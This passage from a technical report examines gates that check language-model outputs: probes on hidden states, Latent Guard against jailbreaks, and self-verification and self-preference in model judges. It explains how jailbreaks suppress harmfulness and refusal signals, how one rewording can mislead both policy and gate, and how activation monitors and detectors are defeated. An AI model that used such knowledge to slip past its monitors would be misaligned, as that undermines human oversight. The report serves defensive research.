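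Language models appear to contain a similar separation. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues examined hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that chat software adds to the instruction.

In the model's hidden states, harmful requests that it refused formed one cluster, and harmless requests that it accepted formed another. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had mistakenly accepted lay closer to the harmful cluster. By the end of the whole prompt, they lay closer to the accepted cluster. The hidden states thus tracked harmfulness at the end of the instruction and the coming refusal or acceptance at the end of the prompt.

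To test whether these signals affected the model's judgement, the researchers added a question to each instruction asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations for a harmless instruction in the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them in the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

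The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction influences the model's judgement. The unchanged "No" is harder to interpret. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to the added question differs from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may promote words that models use when refusing. If so, "No" could mean that the model's judgement had not changed, or only that pushing along the refusal direction made that word more likely.

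Zhao and colleagues also built Latent Guard, a gate that classifies a request by the harmfulness cluster its hidden state is closest to. They tested it on jailbreaks that had succeeded against the model, so its accuracy measures how often it catches the policy's real failures. On Qwen2, Latent Guard caught 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier that doesn't read the policy's features, caught 17.8%.

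This was one of Latent Guard's strongest results, but its advantage will not hold for every attack. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal strong, while others weakened both. *HARC* (2026) also finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and reports that jailbreaks suppress these directions before the model starts its reply. A gate that relies on the harmfulness signal would tend to miss attacks that weaken that signal.

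*HARC* proposes fine-tuning the model to link the two directions, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal. This should reduce the number of failures, but those that remain would more often have a weak harmfulness signal as well, so a probe on that signal would probably catch a smaller share of them.

### Do language models erase anything?

The strict limit applies only if different inputs produce identical features, and there is a strong argument that this almost never happens in language models. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a standard language model almost surely gives every prompt a different hidden state at its last token. The proof works as follows:

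1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final hidden states is an analytic function of the model's weights. This is a very smooth kind of function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
2. It is not zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different states. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of merging them.
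3. A step of gradient descent cannot move a region of weights that has volume into a set that has none. After any fixed number of steps, the probability of a merger is still zero.
4. The vocabulary and the prompt length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the result holds for all of them at once.

The researchers also compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and again found no identical states. Their algorithm recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, using the hidden states at every position.

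The proof treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than this at a length of about 3,900 tokens. Some longer prompts must therefore share a final state, although most prompts of that length are meaningless strings. A gate that reads the states at every token has more information and avoids this limit.

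Different prompts can also produce states that are distinct but extremely close. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers need glasses!* that some different sequences produce final hidden states that are arbitrarily close together, and that low-precision arithmetic makes the problem worse. This is compatible with injectivity, which requires the states to differ but not by any minimum amount. The model uses only the last token's state to produce the next token (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, 2025). If two sequences are too close for the policy's output layer to separate, they will also be hard to separate with a probe on the same state.

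For a linear probe with weights w, the difference between the scores of two hidden states h₁ and h₂, before the final squashing function, is at most

‖w‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A probe can separate very close states only if it has large weights, which also amplify rounding errors and irrelevant differences.

A small probe may be unable to tell dangerous states from harmless ones even when the states are well separated. For example, if five inputs sit at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line and the dangerous ones are at 1 and 3, a probe with a single threshold cannot stop both dangerous inputs without also stopping at least two harmless ones.

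Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the cause is not missing information. Apart from rounding effects, this is true of the prompt's text, but it helps a gate's designers only a little. A large enough gate could in principle reconstruct the prompt from the hidden state and analyse it from the beginning, but it would then be doing the work of a separate model and would lose most of the savings from sharing. For language models, the practical limit is what a small probe can learn to read from a reasonable number of examples.

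The theorem does not cover the image classifiers in the earlier experiments. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision models as an open problem, so feature collapse may actually erase information in those classifiers.

### One input change can affect both components

An attacker who alters an input also alters the features that both the policy and the gate read. If the features change by δ, the policy's linear score changes by w_P · δ and the gate's probe score by w_G · δ, where w_P and w_G are the weight vectors. When these vectors point in similar directions, a change that misleads the policy tends to mislead the gate too.

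In the bluntness and danger example, suppose an attacker rewords the direct poison request so that its bluntness falls from 0.9 to 0. The policy then answers. The danger probe still scores the request 0.9, but a probe that averages the two features scores it 0.45 and lets it through. Even the danger probe would fail if the rewording lowered both features to 0.4. Reading a different feature from the one the policy relies on therefore makes an attack harder but still possible. If the gate has a separate encoder, the same rewording changes the policy's features and the gate's features differently, and the attacker needs both changes to work.

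Experience with image classifiers suggests caution about any gate that reads the policy's own features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examines ten methods for detecting deliberately altered images and finds the task much harder than researchers had believed. Attackers can also defeat monitors that read a model's activations.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a theoretical reason for this difficulty. He considers a detector, meaning a classifier that may reject an input instead of answering. It is robust on an input at distance ε if it answers the original correctly and, for every altered version within that distance, either answers correctly or rejects. From such a detector, he constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

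1. Run the detector on the altered input, and use its answer if it gives one.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of the altered one for any that the detector accepts, and use the answer it gives there.

The search must succeed, because the detector accepts the original input, which is within ε/2 of the altered version. Any other input the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered version and therefore within ε of the original, so the detector's answer there must also be correct.

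Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. Both constructions are impractical because they require searching a vast number of inputs, but they need no additional training data.

Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that researchers had built. One detector was supposedly robust on 75% of images at a distance of 2.9, which implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known one reached 30%. Such a gap does not prove that a claim is false, since an impractically slow classifier might be more robust than existing ones. Tramèr doubts that it would be, because the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power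 does. Stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

For classification tasks, the theorem applies to the policy and gate together, whether or not they share weights. A separate encoder may remove a particular blind spot, but making the whole system robust to every small change is still about as hard as building a classifier that is robust to changes half that size. The theorem is harder to apply to chatbots because a jailbreak may rewrite a whole request, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how far the new version is from the original.

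## Can a model's hidden states reveal its own mistakes better than another model's can?

A gate can check for the policy's mistakes using the hidden states of either the policy itself or a separate model. A probe on the policy's own activations uses what the policy computed while answering. An external probe is trained on the activations of a separate model that is given the question and the finished answer. This requires an extra pass through the second model, so the external probe is only worth having if it catches mistakes that the policy's own probe misses.

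The policy's own states contain some information about its mistakes. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained classifiers on the activations of six open models at the first token of each answer. On trivia questions, the classifiers predicted with about 75% accuracy whether the answer was right. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 57% to 74% of the time, depending on the model.

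### Errors that a model repeats every time

The hardest mistakes to catch may be those a model makes without a sign of doubt. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, identify such mistakes by asking a model the same question repeatedly. They record its greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, and then sample 15 more answers with some randomness. A wrong greedy answer counts as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers mean the same thing, and as an inconsistent error otherwise. A separate model checks whether two answers mean the same thing by testing whether each implies the other.

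A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time has a 46% chance of repeating it in all 15 samples, so an error can meet the definition even when the model's answers vary a little.

Larger models do not seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the number of these errors stayed level or rose slightly as Qwen and Llama models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, while inconsistent errors fell sharply. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the bigger models' mistakes.

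To compare how well detectors handle the two kinds of error, Tan and colleagues built two datasets for each model. One contains only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones, with the same number of errors and correct answers in each. A trained detector therefore cannot do worse on one kind merely because it had fewer examples. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ:

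| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Probe on the model's own states | 0.925 | 0.792 |
| Own probe combined with an external probe | 0.941 | 0.866 |

Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers spread across groups. It does worse than chance on self-consistent errors because these wrong answers almost always fall into a single group, while correct answers sometimes vary a little. The probe is affected less, but its score still drops by 0.13. Across four models and two datasets, the drop ranged from 0.06 to 0.14.

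Checks on a model's reasoning have a similar weakness. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a method that turns the model's written reasoning into a small program, changes a quantity in the question, and tests whether the program predicts the model's new answer. The method missed 95 of 579 wrong pieces of reasoning. If a model misreads the original and altered questions in the same way, the program correctly predicts the model's new answer, so the method doesn't detect the error.

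### Adding a second model's states

Self-consistent errors often differ between models. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore built a cross-model probe, which combines two scores:

error score = (1 − λ) × own probe's score + λ × external probe's score

The external model reads the question and the policy's answer in a single pass, without generating anything. The researchers chose λ on separate validation data.

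For Llama-3.1-8B, adding a probe on Qwen2.5-14B raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.792 to 0.866. But Qwen2.5-14B is also the larger model, so the improvement may come from its greater knowledge and not from its independence. A further experiment helps separate the two. It used four external models to detect self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe scored 0.825:

| External model | Family | External probe alone | Combined with own probe |
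|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Different | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Different | 0.874 | 0.879 |

The external model's size mattered much more than its family. Replacing a 3B external model with one of about 70B raised the external probe's score by about 0.06 in either family, while switching families at the same size changed it by 0.005 at most. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best value of λ was 1, so including the policy's own probe didn't help.

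Family may matter slightly when the two probes are combined. At both sizes, the combined score was about 0.01 higher with a model from the other family. The small Llama model also helped more than Qwen2.5-14B, which brought the combined score to only 0.840 in the main experiment. These results would fit if models in one family miss some of the same mistakes, but the differences are small and the paper gives no error ranges. Llama-3.1-70B also graded all the study's answers. This probably had little effect, because it had the reference answers to work from and a manual check found only one disagreement in 300 grades.

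### What a model might know about itself

Privileged knowledge is information about a model's own correctness that an outside observer cannot obtain. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for it by training probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. A self-probe reads the target's hidden states, and an external probe reads another model's. Both use hidden states computed from the question alone, so an external model cannot gain an advantage by recognising that a particular answer is wrong.

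The main experiment used three models of similar size (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and a model designed to produce text features. It included three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage. For Qwen and Llama, the best external probe did about as well as the self-probe or slightly better. Gemma's self-probe led by about 0.02 on factual questions, but Gemma's states were also usually the best external predictor of the other models' success, so its lead may reflect better features in general.

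However, any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Suppose that models A and B agree in this way on 80 of 100 questions, and that a probe on B's states predicts B's success perfectly but captures nothing specific to A. This probe would still be right about A on 80 questions. It could match a good probe on A's own states even if those states contained information that B's do not.

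Ashuach and colleagues therefore evaluated the probes separately, without retraining them, on the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. On these disagreement subsets, self-probes did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but showed no advantage in mathematics.

The self-probe's advantage on factual questions was small. The headline figure of about 5% is the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that the self-probe closed. After the researchers added the larger Qwen-3-32B as another external model, the raw advantage for the original three models was between 0.015 and 0.034, averaged over layers, and was statistically significant in seven of the nine cases. Together, the raw and percentage figures imply that the self-probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.58 on these questions, where 0.5 is chance.

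The method also favours self-probes. In the example, a probe that perfectly predicts B's success would be wrong about A on all 20 disagreements, because B succeeds exactly where A fails. Selecting only these questions therefore turns the external probe's shortcut into a disadvantage instead of just removing it. A real gate would receive all 100 questions and would not have this disadvantage.

The factual result is still evidence that hidden states contain information specific to each model. If both probes had used only general features of the question, such as its difficulty, the selection would have affected them equally. But the size of the advantage does not reliably indicate how much a self-probe would improve a gate. The lack of an advantage in mathematics is more convincing, because self-probes did no better even under conditions that favoured them. However, one of the two mathematics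 datasets had only 142 to 216 disagreements for each pair of models.

### Stronger models are better predictors

Showing the predictor the policy's answer changes the task, because the predictor can then use its knowledge of the subject to spot a mistake. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning language models to predict whether an answer to an MMLU question is correct. When a model predicts its own correctness in this setup, the gate is a fine-tuned copy of the policy.

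The study compared Llama3-70B with Qwen2.5-72B, which is more accurate on MMLU (83.5% versus 78.3%). AUROC is more informative here than the predictor's accuracy, since a predictor that always guessed Qwen was right would be correct 83.5% of the time.

| Model that answered | Model that predicts | AUROC, answer hidden | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
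| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

When the answers were shown, Qwen predicted the correctness of both models' answers better than Llama did. Its lead was largest on Llama's answers, where it scored 0.875 against Llama's 0.788. Their scores were much closer when the answers were hidden. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness, and that a predictor's general ability matters more.

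Each model in the table predicts both its own correctness and the other's, so averaging over the two models largely cancels out differences in ability. Self-prediction has a higher average AUROC than cross-prediction when answers are hidden (0.755 versus 0.743) but a lower one when they are shown (0.813 versus 0.830). A smaller pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, had the same pattern, with self-prediction ahead by 0.009 when answers were hidden and behind by 0.014 when they were shown.

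The paper gives no error ranges for these differences, so they may be due to chance. If they are real, a model has slightly better information than an outsider about whether it will succeed, but is slightly worse at judging the answer it then gives. The second effect is the one that would matter for a gate that shares weights with its policy, and experiments in which models judge answers in words test it more directly.

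Training on other models' answers also helps predict whether a model is correct. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B, which they call a generalized correctness model, on the answers of eight models. It predicted Qwen3-8B's own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers. For Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, it also outperformed a predictor trained on that model's answers (0.876 versus 0.853). The generalized model had about eight times as many training examples as each specific one, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data. Still, examples from other models would not have helped this much if each model's errors had to be learned separately.

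Results from probes support the same conclusion. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested probes in five models on text by each of the others. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on text by the probe's own model, which suggests that the probes mostly use features of false statements common to all the models.

### Hidden error awareness in reasoning

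Some researchers argue that a model's hidden states reveal errors that are not apparent in its text. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on states recorded while models solved mathematics problems step by step. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe trained on 100 problems separated right from wrong solutions to 200 others with an AUROC of about 0.95. But when the model was asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, its ratings averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

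The 0.95 applies to that one small model. The four others tested on separate problems scored between 0.72 and 0.85. The researchers also report that the first step of a solution is enough to predict failure with an AUROC of 0.787, but this result comes from 89 problems and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.634 to 0.840.

The study's evidence that the signal is hidden is that a classifier counting words in the first step reached only 0.590. Word counts are a weak test of what the text reveals, and the study did not test a second language model's states on the same text. In one of its examples, the model calculated a farmer's weekly milk yield by multiplying the daily yield by 30 instead of 7. The model assigned full confidence to the result, and the probe gave it a high error score. A separate model could have found this mistake by reading the solution.

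Part of the probe's success probably comes from detecting hard problems. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Wrong solutions received higher error scores on average (0.481 compared with 0.278), but only 18 problems had both kinds of solution. In another test, the researchers generated 12 solutions per problem and used the probe to choose the best one. For the 3B model, its choices were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe did no better than a random choice.

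The probes also transferred poorly to other subjects. Those trained on mathematics scored 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC, a set of school science questions, and even probes trained on ARC scored at most 0.69. A gate built this way would need labelled failures from every kind of task it guards.

Probes can also seem more valuable than they are if researchers compare them with weak alternatives. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes models that answered "yes" every time they were asked whether something was valid. Those answers couldn't distinguish valid cases from invalid ones, but the difference between the output-layer scores for "yes" and "no" did so with an AUROC of 0.887, without any probe.

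In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much hidden states add to a detector that already uses the question, the answer's text, token scores and repeated samples. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on cybersecurity tasks. Adding hidden states raised the detector's AUROC by 0.004 when the model had to recall catalogue identifiers and by 0.039 when it answered multiple-choice questions. Hidden states alone detected errors well on the recall task, but the other signals already contained nearly all of that information.

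### Uncertain recall and false beliefs

One possible explanation for many of these results is that a model's hidden states record whether it retrieved a fact securely, but not whether the fact is true. If so, they would reveal when the model is guessing about an obscure person, but not when it confidently recalls something false.

The difference between factual questions and mathematics supports this explanation. The facts a model has stored depend partly on its particular training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself, which any model can read. In the disagreement subsets, the self-probe's advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers, became reliable a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. This pattern fits other research that places fact retrieval in the middle layers.

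Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). They asked Llama-3-8B to complete 12,293 factual statements and sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject of the statement. They measured this dependence by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer, and recording how much the predicted answer changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

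For example, a model may link Barack Obama strongly with Chicago and therefore complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". This is an associated error. If the model knows nothing about a person and picks a plausible city, the error is unassociated. The researchers then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from correct answers:

| Detector | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
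|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The results for Mistral-7B were similar. The method of sorting errors explains part of the contrast, because it defines unassociated errors by weak information flow, which a probe may detect. But it does not explain why the researchers also found that associated errors and correct answers had similar hidden states at the subject's name and at the last token.

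Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views. A gate tested mainly on obscure facts could therefore seem much better than it would be on the questions people usually ask.

Self-consistent errors are a different category because they are defined by repeated answers rather than by information flow. But they also include firmly held false beliefs, and a probe on the model's own states does worse on them too. The probe still does better than chance in both cases, so the states must record more than secure recall.

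The model may also evaluate an answer after producing it. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compare this to recognition, which can reveal that a recalled answer is wrong. They showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and recorded its state at the line break after each answer, before the instruction to check it. Among wrong answers, a probe on this state predicted with an AUROC of 0.958 whether the model would later reject the answer. The best combination of stated confidence and other outward signals reached 0.715.

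This probe predicts the model's verdict, which is often mistaken. Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers, and a gate that followed the predicted verdicts would let most of those errors through. The hidden state contained less information about how to fix mistakes. When the model revised a wrong answer, a probe predicted with an AUROC of only 0.614 whether the new answer would be right, although outward signals did no better than chance.

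If the policy's own states fail mainly on false beliefs, an external probe should help most with those. The cross-model experiments by Tan and colleagues only partly support this. Adding an external probe raised the AUROC more for self-consistent errors than for inconsistent ones in seven of eight comparisons, but the scores for inconsistent errors were already high and had less room to rise. As a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, the average improvement was about 30% for self-consistent errors and 32% for inconsistent ones. The external model seems to help with errors in general rather than especially with confident ones, probably because it answers more questions correctly.

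Cheang and colleagues did not run an external probe on associated errors, which would be a more decisive test. The external model would need to be about as capable as the policy, since a larger one might succeed simply by knowing the right answer.

### Guarding the strongest model

A developer whose policy is the most capable model available cannot use a stronger one as the gate, so the relevant results are those for weaker external models, which are less encouraging. Llama3-70B was worse than Qwen2.5-72B at finding Qwen's mistakes (0.784 versus 0.838). The 3B models scored slightly below Qwen2.5-7B's own probe, and combining them with that probe improved its score by only 0.01 to 0.02. For this developer, a probe on the policy's own states is a reasonable first choice, and adding a probe on another model brings a small improvement.

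A smaller model's hidden states can sometimes reveal a policy's mistakes about as well as the policy's own. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers on hidden states to find the token where a false statement begins in Mistral-7B's answers. The best classifier achieved an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.242 with the states of SmolLM2, a 1.7B model, and 0.221 with Mistral's own. But Mistral's states did better with two of the five types of classifier, and the test set contained only 57 such tokens, so the experiment does not show which model's states are better.

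Small external models do well when the evidence is in the text they read. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes on a separate model that read a document, a question and an answer, to detect claims in the answer that the document does not support. On answers from six different models, the probe had an AUROC of 0.879 with a 3B reader and 0.894 with a 14B reader. Removing a model's answers from the training data lowered the score on that model by only about 0.02. The paper lists scores of 0.803 and 0.809 on the same benchmark for two earlier kinds of probe that read the answering model's own states, but those were tested on Llama answers alone, so they are not directly comparable with the pooled results. An outside reader probably has less of a disadvantage on this task because it can check the answer against the document without knowing the facts itself.

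## Does a model accept its own wrong answers more readily than another model's?

Self-verification, in which the policy checks its own answer in a fresh conversation, can work if checking is easier than solving. To check a proposed solution to an equation, for example, the policy only has to substitute it and see whether both sides match. But the policy checks the answer with the same weights that produced it, so it may repeat the mistake.

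### Medical questions about images

*Verification Mirage* tested this setup with six small open models on five sets of medical questions about images. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Judging by the paper's accuracy figures, they also accepted about 81% of their right answers, so acceptance was only weak evidence that an answer was right.

A model that accepts many of its own wrong answers might simply be lenient towards all wrong answers. To test whether models are especially lenient towards their own, the researchers collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models. Every model then judged every answer with the same prompt, without being told which model had written it.

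They analysed the 122,364 verdicts with a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that estimates several influences at once. It removes the following influences from the comparison:

- Some verifiers accept more wrong answers than others, whoever wrote them.
- Some models make more plausible mistakes, which mislead every verifier more often.
- Acceptance rates differ between datasets, questions and individual answers.
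- A verifier may struggle with a particular question and accept almost any answer to it.

That leaves an odds ratio for each verifier, the factor by which the odds of acceptance rise when the verifier itself wrote the wrong answer. It ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B and was statistically significant for all six models. If a verifier accepts 60% of a certain kind of error from other models (odds of 1.5 to 1), an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean it accepts 78% of its own errors of that kind, and 8.53 would mean 93%.

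The regression probably doesn't adjust fully for hard questions. A verifier's own wrong answers all come from questions it failed, but other models' wrong answers include some to questions it got right, which are easier for it to reject. The regression estimates how hard each question is for each verifier from an average of four or five verdicts, which is too few to do it well. Part of the odds ratio may therefore reflect what the verifier doesn't know rather than who wrote the answer.

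A smaller experiment with 1,200 answers, half of them right, tested whether models favour their own right answers too. On average across the six verifiers, a model accepted its own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and its own right answers 10.5 points more often. Models were therefore more lenient towards their own work, which a designer could offset with a stricter threshold. The 7.1-point difference between the two increases means that they were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in their own work, but more than half of this difference came from one model, Gemma 4.

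### The same mistake or the same author?

A model might accept its own errors because it favours its own style, or because it makes the same mistake again when it checks. To separate these explanations, the researchers had the models answer the questions again without seeing their first answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. In a stricter count, 125 of 1,503 new answers, about 8%, were right. Because the models had no earlier answer to favour in this test, a preference for their own style cannot explain the repeated errors.

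Seeing a proposed answer can also sway a model. The researchers took 255 questions on which Phi-4 had accepted an answer, then gave it a conflicting answer to judge. It accepted the conflicting answer too in 187 cases. Of the 68 pairs in which one answer was "yes" and the other "no", it accepted both answers in 63.

Whether a model accepts a wrong answer also depends on how plausible the answer is. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with wrong answers that the model had not written itself. It changed 75% of the answers that were hardest to recognise as wrong, 93% of the easier ones and 99% of those unrelated to the question.

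#### Self-preference in model judges

Researchers have studied a similar effect, called self-preference, in models that compare or grade answers. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as the judge's score for its own answer minus a reference judgement of that answer's quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead used questions with known answers, and found that strong models were mostly right to prefer their own answers. But when Qwen2.5-72B got a mathematics problem wrong and another model got it right, Qwen still chose its own solution 86% of the time.

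Even this result does not prove that Qwen favours itself, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may also prefer another model's wrong solution to the right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measuring how much more often the judge chose its own than the replacement.

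Most of the apparent self-preference disappeared when models' votes for their own inferior answers were compared with their votes for other models' inferior answers. On a test of general helpfulness, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average of 39.1% of its vote, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. About half of the results that Roytburg and colleagues reproduced from four earlier studies lost statistical significance. Some preference remained, and on the helpfulness test it grew with model size. It was zero or slightly negative for Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, 4.9 points at 7 billion and 11.9 points at 32 billion.

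These judges chose between two answers, whereas a gate usually judges one at a time. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used a task closer to a gate's. Their judges decided whether a piece of code would pass a particular test, and a program checked whether it did. The researchers divided each judge's false acceptance rate on its own failures by its rate on failures from unrelated models. A judge that accepted 10% of its own failures and 5% of the others' would have a ratio of 2.

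The ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and between 0.8 and 2.2 for the other ten judges. On a separate test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, most ratios were close to 1. The ratio of 20 probably overstates GPT-5's bias, because it does not adjust for difficulty. GPT-5 is a strong programmer, so its few failures are likely to be subtle, while weaker models also make obvious mistakes that it can spot.

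Hiding the author's name does little to prevent self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank their own and one another's answers to doctors' questions. Each model ranked its own answers an average of 1.22 places out of eight higher than the other seven did. Revealing the names reduced this gap by less than a tenth of a place. The study measures preference rather than false acceptance, because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers.

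### Verifier gain

A gate improves a system's accuracy only if the answers it accepts are right more often than the policy's answers in general. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure this improvement as

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

The solver is the policy, and precision here is the share of accepted answers that are right. If the policy is right on a share a of questions, and the gate accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, then

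precision = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f)

Suppose that a policy is right 60% of the time and its gate accepts 90% of the right answers. Out of 100 answers, the gate then passes 54 right ones, and the gain depends on how many wrong ones it passes:

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers passed | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 60.0% | 0 points |
| 70% | 28 | 65.9% | 5.9 points |
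| 30% | 12 | 81.8% | 21.8 points |

For a gate that withholds the answers it rejects, verifier gain equals the policy's error rate minus the selective risk. Lu and colleagues were considering a system that instead samples new answers until the gate accepts one. Verifier gain can overstate the improvement there, because resampling doesn't help on questions the policy always gets wrong, however good the gate is. Still, in tests with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per question, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

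### Self, same-family and cross-family verification

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, school mathematics and graduate-level science. Their main comparison used 21 models that had been post-trained to follow instructions or reason. They compared how models judged their own answers (self-verification), answers from other models in the same family (intra-family verification) and answers from other families (cross-family verification).

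Gains were smallest when models verified their own answers and largest when they verified answers from other model families. Models that solved more problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and their own families, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, as measured by a separate model that compares texts by meaning.

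However, these comparisons do not separate the effects of kinship and solver strength. When a strong model checks itself, the mistakes it has to find are few and often subtle. When it checks other families, many of the solvers are weaker and leave more room for improvement. A policy that is already right 95% of the time cannot gain more than 5 points from any gate. The crossed design in *Verification Mirage* is better here because it adjusts for how easily each model's errors mislead verifiers in general.

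The families are also an imperfect guide to shared weights. The models in the "DeepSeek" family are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, so some cross-family pairs have a common ancestor.

#### Models that already check their work

A small gain from self-verification may also mean that the policy already checked its answer while writing the solution. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", which appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from checking their answers again.

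A low catch rate in self-verification does not always mean that the model has become worse at checking. Suppose a model makes 40 mistakes in 100 answers and can recognise 20 of them. If it checks only after answering, its gate catches half of the mistakes. If it checks while solving and corrects those 20, its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but a gate that repeats the same check catches none of the remaining 20 mistakes.

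#### Different patterns in difficult proofs

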